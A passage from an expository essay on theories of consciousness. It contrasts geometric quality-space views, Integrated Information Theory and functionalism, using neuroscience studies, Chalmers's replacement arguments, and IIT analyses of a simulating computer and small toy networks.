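Fleming and Shea describe several ways to chart a space. Participants can rate how similar two stimuli are, pick the odd one out of three, or arrange pictures so that similar ones lie near each other. The judgments fill a table like the dissimilarity matrix, and multidimensional scaling then arranges points in a few dimensions so that the distances between them fit the table. Psychophysicists, who study how sensations depend on physical stimuli, also measure the smallest change that a person can notice. For weights it is about 2 percent, which is 1 gram for a 50-gram weight and 2 grams for a 100-gram weight. These changes can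 serve as units of distance.

A quality space can differ in shape from the physical ordering of the stimuli. Wavelengths of visible light lie on a line from red to violet. Experienced hues form a circle, because the purples, which no single wavelength produces, join violet to red. Adding saturation turns the circle into a disc, and adding lightness turns the disc into a lopsided solid. If some neural structure corresponds to colour experience, it should therefore resemble the solid rather than the spectrum.

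Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, argues that a colour experience is what it is because of its relations to other colour experiences, such as similarity. He asks how we could account for the similarity of red to orange if the look of red were a self-contained property. This question is hard for anyone who thinks the look of red is simple, but easier for IIT, because two cause-effect structures can have similar arrangements.

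Lyre also appeals to the limits of perception. People can distinguish millions of colours by comparing them, but they struggle to identify a shade on its own. The philosopher David Papineau points out that someone may be able to tell two similar blues apart side by side but not one after the other. A poor memory for shades would have the same effect. Temperature is a better example. If a person cools one hand, warms the other and puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels warm to the cooled hand and cool to the warmed one. Each sensation tracks the difference in temperature between the hand and the water.

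Lyre's most general argument is that the brain works on a purely relational basis because it receives only differences in how often and when neurons fire. Light, whatever it may be in itself, changes the membrane of a receptor in the eye, and after some further steps a train of spikes leaves the retina. IIT's proponents could accept all of this, since the effects that neurons have on one another are also relations. The argument counts against simple, unrelated qualities more than it supports similarity.

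People who accept quality spaces disagree about how much of the space affects a single experience. Fleming and Shea distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In one, a person experiences only the relations among qualities currently present in their experience, such as the contrast between a red cup and an orange cloth. They compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury stands at one level and does not display the other levels it could reach. In the other, the whole space affects how each point in it feels, much as the blue dot on a phone's map shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the map. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau concludes that, on this version, a creature that could only ever experience one flash of light would not experience it as having any particular colour.

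In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Lyre and Kob (2021) infer that because people with red-green colour blindness have a differently shaped colour space, they should experience every colour differently from people with typical colour vision, even the blues and yellows they distinguish without difficulty.

### From experienced similarity to neural distance

Some cells in the visual system respond in opposite ways to paired colours. In a model with three such pairs (red and green, blue and yellow, black and white), every colour has three coordinates, one for the activation of each kind of cell. The philosopher Paul Churchland showed in 2005 that the Munsell colour solid, a widely used arrangement of colours by similarity, maps onto a region of this space. He used the model to predict "chimerical" colours, which no surface reflects but which people can see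 in afterimages.

As Fleming and Shea state the general claim, two experiences are similar to the degree that the activation patterns responsible for them lie close together in activation space. The patterns need not be close together in the brain, and it does not matter which neurons produce them.

Fink and colleagues turn this idea into a test for locating the neural basis of an experience. They assume a mapping, *h*, that assigns an experience to each neural state of the right kind. The mapping preserves structure if every relevant relation among neural states has a counterpart among experiences:

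R(n₁, n₂, n₃) ⇒ S(h(n₁), h(n₂), h(n₃))

For example, R might be "n₁ is closer to n₂ than to n₃", and S might be "the first experience is more like the second than like the third". In the two-unit network with distances of 5, 12 and 13, the pattern for red is closer to the pattern for orange than to the pattern for blue. If the mapping preserves structure, red must look more like orange than like blue.

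The mapping has to cover every experience in the domain, but it may assign several neural states to the same experience. Fink and colleagues allow this because a brain can change, for example by losing some neurons, without any change in how the person sees colours.

This leads to their structural similarity constraint, under which a brain area can be the substrate of colour experience only if its activity patterns share the structure of colour space. Activity without that structure may accompany every experience of red and still be only a correlate. Kleiner warns that the mapping is an assumption open to criticism. The constraint can exclude an area only if experience and its substrate share a structure.

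### Neural geometry and people's judgments

Fink and colleagues apply the constraint to a study of colour by Brouwer and Heeger (2009), who used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed people eight colours of equal lightness, evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space designed so that distances match the differences people perceive. Brouwer and Heeger then plotted the brain's responses along the two dimensions that captured most of their variation.

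In V4, a visual area involved in colour, the responses formed a closed loop with the hues in the right order. They did not do so in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and in the motion area MT+ they were arranged at random. Yet a computer could identify the colours more accurately from activity in V1 than in V4. V1 thus has plenty of information about colour but arranges it differently from how people experience it. Fink and colleagues conclude that V4 is the best current candidate for the substrate of colour experience. V4 also matched best in 2013, when Brouwer and Heeger repeated the work with a different colour space.

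The match in V4 was imperfect, and Brouwer and Heeger compared V4 activity with a standard colour space, not with similarity judgments from the people they scanned. Fink and colleagues add that different psychophysical methods produce slightly different colour spaces, so how well a brain area matches depends partly on which space researchers choose.

In a study that Fleming and Shea discuss, Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues (2019) used people's judgments of how alike the objects in 118 images were in several respects, including shape, colour, function and background. For each small sphere of brain tissue, the researchers calculated a dissimilarity matrix from the fMRI responses and correlated it with the matrices of judgments. After they separated the contributions of the different respects, each correlated with activity in a different part of the ventral visual cortex, the pathway that supports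 object recognition. These separate correlations are harder to attribute to one conspicuous feature, such as size, than a single overall match between brain and judgment would be.

A third case involves faces and uses finer recordings. *Local neuronal relational structures underlying the contents of human conscious experience* (Malach, 2021) describes a study in which Davidesco and colleagues (2014) recorded from electrodes inside the brain while people looked at faces. Participants also arranged printed photographs of the faces, placing similar-looking ones closer together. The distances between photographs correlated strongly with the distances between activity patterns in face-selective areas, but not with those in early visual cortex.

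Malach takes another result from his laboratory as evidence that experience depends on the geometry of activity rather than its strength. When a picture stays on a screen for a second and a half, activity in the neurons selective for it falls by about 80 percent, but the picture looks the same throughout. The shape of the activity pattern and its relations to other patterns remain stable. The finding also limits which geometry could matter. If every count in the two-unit network fell by 80 percent, its distances would shrink from 5, 12 and 13 to 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The experience does not fade in proportion, so its character can depend at most on the ratios of the distances, or on some other measure that ignores overall activity.

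According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026), results from several methods indicate that distances between neural states track similarities between experiences, and that clusters of states reflect categories. Fleming and Shea are more cautious about the stable patterns, noting that different neuronal implementations can produce the same geometry, so stability alone does not show that the whole space shapes each experience.

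### Evidence, necessity and sufficiency

These studies bear on three claims that are easily confused. The weakest is that matching geometry is evidence that two systems have experiences of similar character. A stronger claim is that matching geometry is necessary for experiences of the same character. The third is that it is sufficient, so any two conscious systems with the same geometry have experiences of the same character. Only the third claim implies that two conscious networks with equal distances but different wiring have experiences of the same character. If matching geometry is merely necessary, their experiences could still differ.

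Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the use of geometry as a method. He worries that researchers who doubt the philosophical claims will reject the method too. Fleming and Shea also separate the method from the philosophical claims. Even if the similarities among colours only accompanied colour experiences and didn't make them what they are, scientists could still use those similarities to argue for V4 over V1. Criticism of the philosophical claims, such as Negro's (2025) in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, therefore doesn't undermine the use of geometry as evidence. An IIT proponent can also accept this use, and expect similar cause-effect structures to go with similar activation patterns in ordinary brains.

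Fink and colleagues argue that a structural match is necessary, but only for the structure that shows up in experience. Because several neural states can lead to one experience, two people could see colours alike even though their tables of neural distances differ. Fink and colleagues' constraint also selects an area by comparing how well each one fits, so it could not distinguish between two areas that fitted equally well.

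Lyre goes further with his first assumption, that a place in a quality space "fully" individuates an experience, meaning that the place determines which experience it is. He illustrates this with three objects that are 3, 4 and 5 metres apart. Each has a unique pair of distances to the other two, so the relations alone identify it. The same holds for the red, orange and blue patterns at distances of 5, 12 and 13, where red is the one whose distances are 5 and 13.

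Relations can't determine which point is which experience in a symmetrical structure. If we rotate Brouwer and Heeger's ring of eight hues by one step, each hue moves to its neighbour's position but every distance stays the same, so the distances would not determine which point is red. The full colour solid is irregular, which makes Lyre's claim more plausible for colour than the ring suggests. The claim will be least plausible for simple sensations with few relations, such as hunger and fullness.

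Lyre's second assumption, that neural structure mirrors the structure of experience, links the quality space to the brain. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* develops the similar position that neural structures ground the structures of experience. If that is right, the neural structure fixes the character of the experience.

This position does not imply that two systems with equal distance tables have the same experiences. Some differences in a neural table may not affect experience, which is why the mapping is many-to-one. Equal tables guarantee equal experiences only if the same differences matter in both systems. Because of Newman's problem, Lyre thinks a bare pattern of relations is not enough, and he requires some of the relations to stand for relations in space and time. In *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, Paßler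 and Doerig (2024) argue that the surrounding computation determines what the dimensions of an activation space are, and thereby what a person experiences.

Malach comes close to holding that representational geometry is sufficient to fix the content of an experience. He compares each activity pattern in a brain area to a barcode and holds that what an experience feels like depends on how similar its barcode is to all the others the area could produce. In Rosenthal's theory, by contrast, a state becomes conscious when the person has a higher-order thought about it, and that thought places the state's quality in a space of similarities. Two people whose visual areas had exactly the same geometry could then differ in how things look to them if their higher-order thoughts differed.

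### What remains of the conflict with IIT

Most of these claims concern systems that already have experience. Lyre explicitly limits his theory to the specific content of conscious states, so it does not explain when a state is conscious. He leaves the general mechanism to other theories and considers his view compatible with several, including higher-order theories and global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. In *Can qualia be geometric?*, Estrada (2026) offers a new geometric account of colour and similarly separates how colour representations relate to one another from why physical processes come with any experience.

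When people report seeing a briefly flashed face, neurons in face-selective areas produce a burst of activity that outlasts the flash by hundreds of milliseconds. Malach calls this burst an ignition and suggests that neurons drive it by exciting one another through recurrent loops, which binds them into a group. In his account, a pattern with the right geometry remains unconscious without ignition. He acknowledges that direct evidence for the role of recurrent processing in awareness is still lacking.

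Malach's mechanism matters because of a result that might otherwise count against his theory. Grossman and colleagues (2019) compared activity in people's face-selective areas with activity in a purely feedforward artificial network trained to recognise faces. The geometry of the network's middle layers correlated with that of the human brain. If geometry were sufficient for the presence of experience, those layers would consciously see faces. Malach concludes that such geometries can also serve automatic, unconscious processing. IIT also implies that a feedforward network has no experience, but for a different reason, which is that the network's system phi is zero.

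A geometric theory that leaves open which systems have experiences therefore doesn't conflict with IIT over pairs in which one network is feedforward. The two still conflict when both networks are recurrent and count as complexes, and their geometries match but their cause-effect structures differ. IIT then implies that the networks' experiences differ in character, while the view that geometry is sufficient implies that they are the same.

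Lyre thinks the opposition is deeper. He calls IIT "intrinsicalism about phenomenality, and thus the opposite of structuralism", and he objects to its implication that a feedforward network could match a conscious system's behaviour without experience. But a theory that covers only the specific content of experience cannot settle whether such a network has experience, so Lyre needs a separate account of when experience is present to support this objection.

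Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory needs attention*, place IIT much nearer to the structuralists, because the theory explains differences between experiences by differences in structure. Both descriptions are fair, since in IIT the structure lies within a single state of the system, while for Lyre it lies in the relations between one experience and all the others.

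### Wiring as implementation

Someone who thinks geometry is sufficient can treat wiring as one of several ways to produce it. The main reason is that neural connections form and disappear throughout life, yet colours go on looking much the same. Fink and colleagues take this to show that different neural arrangements can support the same experience. This is not decisive against IIT, because a small change in wiring might also change the cause-effect structure only slightly.

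A second reason comes from Grossman's network. It developed a geometry similar to a brain's, although its units, training and connections are very different. Malach compares this to flies and aeroplanes, which both have wings despite their different origins. From that, an observer who knew nothing about aerodynamics could infer that wings matter for flight. Malach argues that the shared geometry must likewise matter for recognising faces. The comparison supports a role for geometry in recognition, which the network performs, more than a role in experience, which Malach does not attribute to the network.

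Malach nevertheless ties geometry to wiring in the brain. Electrical stimulation of a face-selective area can distort how faces look, and stimulation can produce experiences without the area's usual input. He infers that the information that makes an experience one of a face, and not of movement, must be stored within the area. He thinks it is most likely stored in the dense lateral connections between neighbouring neurons, whose layout varies from one area to another. These connections matter to him because of the geometry they produce, and he leaves open whether inputs from other areas also shape that geometry, as they do in the feedforward network.

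Proponents of IIT are suspicious of this appeal to wiring. Fleming and Shea cite an experiment in which training meant to strengthen lateral connections changed how far apart people perceived two locations to be. In *Beyond accommodation*, Ellia and Tsuchiya (2025) point out in response that IIT's proponents had predicted such distortions of experienced space, and they ask why lateral connections should matter to a theory that explains consciousness by what a system does.

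A defender of geometry can answer that changing the connections changes the activation patterns, or the range of patterns that the area can produce. This explains why some changes in wiring affect experience, but the explanation came after IIT's prediction. It also implies that a change in connections should make no difference to experience if it leaves every possible pattern and every distance between patterns the same.

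### Correlation and constitution

A correlation between neural distances and similarity judgments does not show that the geometry constitutes the experience. To place two photographs of faces close together, a person needs some brain activity that registers the faces' similarity. That activity might be the experience, but it might also come before the experience, result from it or share a cause with it. *The correlation/constitution distinction problem* argues that this difficulty affects the whole search for neural correlates, because researchers really want to find what constitutes consciousness but have no empirical way to distinguish it from what correlates with consciousness.

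Fink and colleagues offer a partial reply. A single neural signal can easily correlate with a single experience, but an area is much less likely to reproduce an entire quality space by chance, since even eight colours have 28 pairwise distances. Requiring a match to the whole space also excludes areas, such as V1, that ordinary decoding would let through. This reply deals well with chance correlations, but less well with an area that passes the whole structure on to the areas that produce judgments. Such an area would match the judgments whether or not it was the basis of the experience.

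Lyre's more radical reply is that if an experience has no character beyond its relations to other experiences, then a neural structure that mirrors those relations leaves no further quality to explain. Ellia and Tsuchiya object that placing mental states in a quality space from outside does not explain why they feel as they do to the system itself. Lyre's reply depends on the view that character is relational, while the objection depends on the view that an explanation must begin from the system's own perspective. Both theories face the demand for proof of constitution, because IIT's identity also goes beyond any correlation. IIT's proponents defend that identity as a good explanation.

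Haun and Tononi raise another objection in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*. They observe that one can decode spatial properties from the retina, or from a digital camera's sensor, just as well as from the cortex. They argue that the spatial organisation lies in the mind of the person who interprets the activity, and that the activity is meaningless without a causal context. Defenders of geometry can reply that their theory does not apply to a camera, because a camera has no experience, and that the distances between patterns are facts about those patterns, whoever calculates them.

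That reply is sound once someone has chosen the units, but the choice can change the result. Suppose a researcher adds a third unit to the network whose distances were 5, 12 and 13, and the new unit fires 12 times for orange light and never for red or blue. The distance between red and orange rises from 5 to √(5² + 12²) = 13, so red is now as far from orange as it is from blue. Whether the unit belongs in the calculation depends on whether it contributes to the experience, and we can't determine that from the distances.

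Under IIT's selection rule, only units in the complex count. Malach uses cortical area boundaries and ignition to assemble the relevant group of units, and he lists the boundaries of a geometry among the open questions. A theory based on geometry therefore needs some account of how units belong together before it can determine which distances matter.

Intervention could provide better evidence than correlation. Fleming and Shea propose changing the structure of a brain area's activation space and then recreating the same local pattern, perhaps by using light to activate selected neurons in an animal. If the whole space contributes to each experience, the experience should change even though the pattern has not. They compare this to cutting a piece out of a paper map, which leaves the blue dot in place but changes its relations to the rest of the map. If only the relations present in the experience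 matter, the change should not affect qualities that the remaining neurons can still represent.

A positive result would support the whole-structure version over the thermometer version, but it would not favour geometry over IIT. Disabling silent neurons also alters the cause-effect structure, so IIT's proponents predict a change in experience too. To separate the two theories, an experimenter would have to alter how the units affect one another while preserving both the patterns and the distances between them.

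## The view that the organisation of the computation fixes experience

Functionalism combines parts of the other two views. Functionalists agree with IIT that the way a system's parts affect one another matters, so they do not expect a table of distances between activation patterns to determine what an experience is like. But they look for those effects at the level of the computation, for example among the firing rates of neurons or the variables of a program, and they do not require that level to have the highest system phi. They think it makes no difference what the parts are made of, as long as they play the same roles.

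### Organisational invariance

David Chalmers gave this position its best-known form, the principle of organisational invariance, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). According to the principle, if one system has experiences, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has experiences of exactly the same character. A functional organisation is defined by the number of components, the possible states of each, and the rules for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. Chalmers adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states, since a sleeping twin might share a person's organisation but not the person's current experience.

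On this view, everything except the organisation of the computation may vary without changing the experience. The two-unit loop in which A and B copy each other could consist of neurons, transistors or water valves. Even the distances between activation patterns may vary. In the network whose unit A fires 2 times for red and orange and 14 times for blue, an engineer could replace A with an electronic part that holds 1 volt for red and orange and 2 volts for blue, and adjust the connections so that every other unit responds as before. If an experimenter then enters the voltages in place of the counts, the distance between orange and blue falls from 12 to 1, while red and orange remain 5 apart. Orange is now closer to blue than to red, although every component still does the same job. A defender of geometry could measure distance by what the states do rather than by their size, but such a measure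 would already depend on causal organisation.

"Fine-grained" here means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough for the brain, and that a coarser level might be too.

Critics have objected that whether an object performs a computation depends on how an observer interprets it. The philosopher John Searle argued that his wall could count as running a word-processing program, given a suitable interpretation of its states. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, replies that every transition in the program must also correspond to a reliable causal transition in the object. A computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states. The wall would have to make the right transition if it were put in any of these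 states, including those it never enters.

### Fading and dancing qualia

Philosophers call the qualities of experiences "qualia". Opponents of the principle have imagined systems that share a person's organisation but have no qualia, such as the population of China acting out the roles of neurons. They have also imagined systems with different qualia, which see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers accepts that one can conceive of such systems without contradiction, but argues that they could not exist under the actual laws of nature.

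Chalmers's fading qualia argument concerns whether a system has experience at all. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with the same organisation, experiences nothing. Surgeons could then turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job. If experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would remove an entire field of experience, and swapping the neuron and chip back and forth would switch the field on and off. Chalmers finds such a jump implausible, so he supposes that experience fades gradually. He imagines a being halfway along the series, Joe, who watches a basketball game and exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe is conscious and rational, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way of finding out.

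The dancing qualia argument also covers the character of experience. If the copy sees blue where the person sees red, two systems in the series must differ noticeably in colour experience but physically only in a modest piece of circuitry. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that piece in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Each flip would change the person's experience between red and blue. But because the organisation stays the same, the person would keep making the same judgments and never notice a change.

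Both arguments assume that a rational being could not be so badly mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers offers them as reasons for finding the alternatives implausible rather than as proof. Mogensen argues in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that one can resist the fading argument by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure. Vagueness about whether experience is present is less useful against the switch argument, because the person definitely sees some colour on either setting. IIT's proponents can instead reject the assumption that both arguments share. They hold that a judgment, in the sense that matters here, is something a system does, and that a system can keep doing the same things while its experience changes.

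### Same outputs, different organisation

Chalmers's account of computation shows why a functionalist need not treat a recurrent network and its unrolled version alike, even though their outputs are the same. We can describe the behaviour of any finite machine by giving each overall state a single label and listing the rules for moving between labels, but this description leaves out the machine's parts. Chalmers prefers what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, which describes each state as a list of values, one per component. A physical system implements it only if separate parts of the system carry those values and affect one another as the rules require.

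Unrolling a loop adds copies of its units, so the feedforward version has a different organisation at the level of units. Organisational invariance therefore does not imply that the two have the same experiences or that they have different ones, because the principle covers only systems with the same organisation. If a coarser level of description were enough to fix experience, the difference in organisation between the loop and its unrolled version might disappear.

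In two papers from June 2026, the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai and the philosopher Shuqin Ma try to specify more exactly which organisation has to match. They call their view intrinsic computational functionalism. In earlier work, they had counted two states as the same if the system would respond identically to every possible series of future inputs. That definition made a recurrent network, its unrolled version and a table of stored answers equivalent. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) consider the definition incomplete because it treats the system as a black box.

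Their toy model shows what it misses. A system has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and receives an input *u*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if exactly one of the old *x* and the input was 1. The output is *x*. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, the system runs as follows:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input *u* | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
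| Internal *y* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A recurrent machine can store *x* and *y* in two registers (small memory units) and overwrite them at each step. An unrolled machine has a separate part for each variable at each time, and gives the same outputs until its layers run out. If an experimenter fixes the recurrent machine's *y* register at 0, the outputs become 0, 0, 0, 0. Fixing the unrolled machine's part for *y* at time 1 at 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, because a different part stores *y* at time 2. The experimenter can get all zeros from the unrolled machine only by fixing several parts together, because no single part plays the role that the register plays throughout the recurrent machine's run.

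A lookup table that stores the right output for every history of inputs does worse, because it has no value of *y* for the experimenter to fix unless someone has built it to keep and update one. A device that replays one recorded run does even worse, because it would give the wrong outputs as soon as the inputs changed.

Kanai and Ma's criterion of sameness generalises this test. One system realises the organisation of another if there is a one-to-one translation, *h*, between their states, their inputs, the interventions one can make on them and the measurements one can take of their parts, such that

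h(next state of B from *s*, after intervention *a* and input *u*) = next state of M from h(*s*), after h(*a*) and h(*u*)

Here B might be a brain and M a machine. The translation must also map every measurement of B's parts over time to the corresponding measurement of M's parts. If an experience depends only on this organisation, then any machine that meets the criterion has the same experience. Kanai and Ma point out that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and that it remains an assumption that experience depends only on this organisation. Since no machine could match a brain exactly, they add an approximate version, which assumes that a small difference in organisation makes at most a proportionally small difference to experience.

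The criterion is stricter than a comparison of geometries. The two-unit networks that swap or keep their states have the same geometry for light and darkness, but turning on only one unit distinguishes them. On this view, they need not have the same experience. Kanai and Ma do not claim that every such difference matters, though. The lasting register would be relevant on a theory that ties experience to recurrence, but might not be on another theory.

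### Whose states are they?

The criterion would be useless if an observer could choose any states to translate, so the companion paper, Ma and Kanai (2026), *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, sets two conditions. A property relevant to consciousness must not depend on how anyone labels the system's variables. It must also consist in variables that constrain one another, and an experimenter must be able to detect those constraints by changing the variables.

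The paper grants that the same series of voltages could stand for a Beethoven symphony or for stock prices, and that nothing in the voltages favours either reading. But a scientist can be wrong about which variables to study and how to intervene on them. If they divide a system into the wrong parts, the effects they predict fail to appear, whereas changing what the voltages stand for changes no predictions.

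One of Ma and Kanai's examples is a Hopfield network, a recurrent network that settles into one of several stored patterns. A small push to one unit dies away as the network returns to its pattern, but a push that crosses a boundary between patterns sends it to another one. A table of the network's inputs and outputs has no such boundaries. The Hopfield network meets both conditions, but these are only necessary for consciousness, and Ma and Kanai do not consider the network a plausible candidate. They also think a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, fails the second condition from one session to the next, because its internal activations are transient and anything that persists is in the stored text, an external memory or the fixed weights.

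### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

IIT's proponents reject any criterion that a simulation could meet by carrying out the right steps. Albantakis and colleagues had already described two small systems that perform the same function, counting inputs. They report that both systems form complexes of three units with a system phi of 2 ibits, but specify completely different distinctions and relations, and that one has a much lower structure Phi. On IIT, the two systems would therefore differ in what their experience is like.

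Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, extend the argument to a computer. They designed a basic stored-program computer of 117 gates to simulate a target network of four on/off logic gates, P, Q, R and S, which act directly on one another. Four registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the current state of the simulation, and other parts hold the target's transition table as a program. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among signals, uses the current state to find the next one in the program. A buffer holds the result until a clock lets the registers change. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the target, but the simulation goes through the same sequence of states as the target indefinitely.

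The four gates form a single complex with a structure Phi that is high for such a small system. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computer as a whole has a system phi of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a structure Phi above 6.

IIT's rule about the weakest point helps explain the zero. Every way of cutting the four gates apart removes some influence. In a clocked computer, the clock controls when the registers change, but the registers do not act back on the clock. A cut that blocks influence only from the registers to the clock therefore removes nothing, so system phi is zero. Leaving the clock out of the set would not produce a large complex either. P acts on the other gates directly, but P′ can affect the other registers only through the multiplexer and the buffer that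 follows it. Marshall and colleagues call such shared pathways bottlenecks and argue that they prevent a complex with high structure Phi from forming.

One could look for the missing structure at a coarser grain, since the four registers, checked only once every eight updates, have the same transition table as P, Q, R and S. IIT allows coarser units but requires each to have irreducible causes and effects of its own, so that a theorist cannot build an integrated whole from components that lack integration. Marshall and colleagues find that the units of the computer that meet this requirement do not correspond to the function it performs. For instance, the multiplexer does not belong to any one register, because all four share it.

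A second target system has four new gates, W, X, Y and Z, which carry out Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of on/off cells. Its cause-effect structure differs substantially from that of the first four gates. The computer, now running a different program, keeps the same kind of small, simple structures. It can therefore share a function with a system whose structure is very different from its own, and its structure can stay much the same when its function changes.

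### Network diagrams and chips

An arrow in a neural network diagram means that one number is used to calculate another. When an ordinary chip runs the calculation, the physical influences are among its transistors, and IIT counts only those influences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which classifies objections to machine consciousness, describes IIT's notion of causal power as independent of "what can be virtually run at a higher level".

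On IIT, then, a recurrent model and a feedforward model running on the same ordinary chip do not differ in the way their diagrams do. Running the recurrent model does not make the chip a large complex. The chip is also not feedforward when it runs the feedforward model, because its registers and clocks contain loops whatever the program. The rule that a feedforward network has a system phi of zero applies only to networks physically built with one-way connections. If the two networks in the opening question are programs, IIT requires comparing the structure of the physical systems that run them rather than the structure of the programs.

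IIT's proponents have become more confident about this over time. *Consciousness* (2014) offered only a suspicion that a computer simulating a brain would break down into many small complexes, because each element in a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs. Findlay and colleagues later gave a worked example, but their machine has only 117 units. Extending the result to a commercial graphics processor (GPU), which runs thousands of operations in parallel, depends on an argument about architecture. Marshall and colleagues contend that their design can be enlarged to simulate any system, and that the features which break it up would remain at every size. A GPU is not simply a larger copy of that design, so the argument has to assume that GPUs contain similar bottlenecks.

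IIT does not favour neurons over silicon as such. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Neuromorphic hardware, in which physical circuits stand for individual neurons and signal to one another in parallel, comes closer to such a structure than an ordinary chip does. Marshall and colleagues regard it as promising because it lacks central bottlenecks, but without them it also lacks the shortcuts that made the 117-unit computer tractable to analyse. They have proposed modelling such a system while it simulates a known target. They leave open whether its cause-effect structure will be poor, rich but unrelated to the target's, or rich and similar to it. To compare the structures, they would need a distance measure that does not depend on how the units are numbered,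 much as a dissimilarity matrix for activation patterns does not.

A functionalist cannot get the answer from the diagram either, but for a different reason. In Kanai and Ma's toy model, the recurrent machine stands out because one physical part carries *y* throughout. But a program for a recurrent network may write each new value of *y* to a new place in memory, and a program for the unrolled version may reuse one place. Whether either program has the lasting component that the criterion requires would depend on how it uses the hardware, and on whether a variable that moves about in memory can count as one component.

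Ma and Kanai discuss GPUs only in a comparison with photosynthesis. A GPU that simulates a chloroplast makes no glucose, because glucose requires the chemistry, and the chip's parts do not respond to light and temperature as a chloroplast does. If consciousness likewise depended on the brain's chemistry, a simulated brain would not be conscious. If consciousness depends on a coarser pattern of causes and effects, the question is whether the chip realises that pattern at the right grain. They leave this question open and hold that neuromorphic and analogue hardware should be judged on its own merits.

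### The functionalist reply

Kanai and Ma object to the choice of units behind the simulation result. They argue that classifying a machine as a stored-program computer and then taking its hardware elements as the units brings in an outsider's point of view. The system's own organisation might be clearer in units that combine many hardware elements, such as weighted mixtures of them. Marshall and colleagues did consider coarser units, so the objection is not entirely fair to them, but it does show that the result depends on IIT's rules about which coarser units are allowed.

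The 117-unit computer shows how much depends on those rules. Kanai and Ma do not analyse it, but it closely resembles the recurrent machine in their toy model, which they say can consist of memory cells controlled by a clock. If an experimenter sets P′ at the start of a cycle, eight updates later the registers will hold the values that P, Q, R and S would hold one step after the same change to P. If the program stays fixed and the register states count as the system's own, the computer seems to realise the organisation of the four gates. It would then share the character of any experience the four gates had, whereas according to IIT it has at most 24 tiny experiences unlike theirs.

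IIT's exclusion postulate allows experience only at the grain where system phi is highest. Kanai and Ma leave open the possibility that one system supports experience at several grains at once. Chalmers similarly holds that one object runs many computations at the same time, none of which is "the" computation it performs. Functionalists therefore need not tie experience to the hardware, but they need a way to choose between grains, because two networks may have the same organisation at one grain and different organisations at a finer one. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have no principle for making this choice. Until they find one, their criterion can be used to test whether two networks match at a given grain, but not whether that match fixes what their experience is like.

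Functionalists can also use the replacement arguments against IIT, as *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) does. IIT's proponents need not object to every replacement, since the cause-effect structure could survive if each chip took over one neuron's connections and counted as a single unit. But if a shared processor takes over the work of many neurons, the direct influences among them disappear even though each step of the computation remains. On IIT, the person's experience would then change or vanish, but they would go on describing the same bright colours. Chalmers treats this outcome as a reason to doubt any theory that implies it, while Findlay and colleagues accept it as a consequence of theirs.

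The four gates cannot settle the matter, because nobody can ask them what they experience. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that such small models help to work out what a theory implies and whether it is coherent. She doubts that a theory's defenders are entitled to add a minimum size or a biological requirement just to avoid calling a tiny system conscious. On her account, the computer simulation shows that IIT allows two systems to perform the same function without having the same experience. The simulation gives someone who rejects IIT's postulates no independent reason to accept that conclusion.

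Small models also helped provoke the unfolding argument, according to which no experiment could confirm a theory like IIT. Albantakis expects neither that argument nor more capable machines to decide between IIT and functionalism. She argues that the evidence has to come from healthy adults who can report their experiences, and that researchers can use toy models to work out what to look for. She uses these models to predict, for example, that changing the connections within a person's main complex should change the experience even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

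## Small networks with the same geometry and different causal structure

Two on/off units are enough to show that a network's causal structure can change while its geometry stays the same. Suppose an experimenter sets units A and B to one of four inputs, 00, 01, 10 or 11, with A's state first, and then leaves the network to run. Three differently wired networks respond as follows:

| Network | Rule | Response to the input 01 |
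|---|---|---|
| Loop | A takes B's state and B takes A's | 01, then 10, then 01 |
| Two self-copiers | Each unit keeps its own state | 01, then 01, then 01 |
| Feedforward copy | Each unit in a second layer takes the state of the unit below it | 01 in the first layer, 01 in the second |

For on/off units, the simplest measure of distance is the Hamming distance, the number of units whose states differ between two patterns. The Euclidean distance is its square root. The patterns 01 and 10 differ in both units, so their Hamming distance is 2. The dissimilarity matrix for the four inputs is:

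| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

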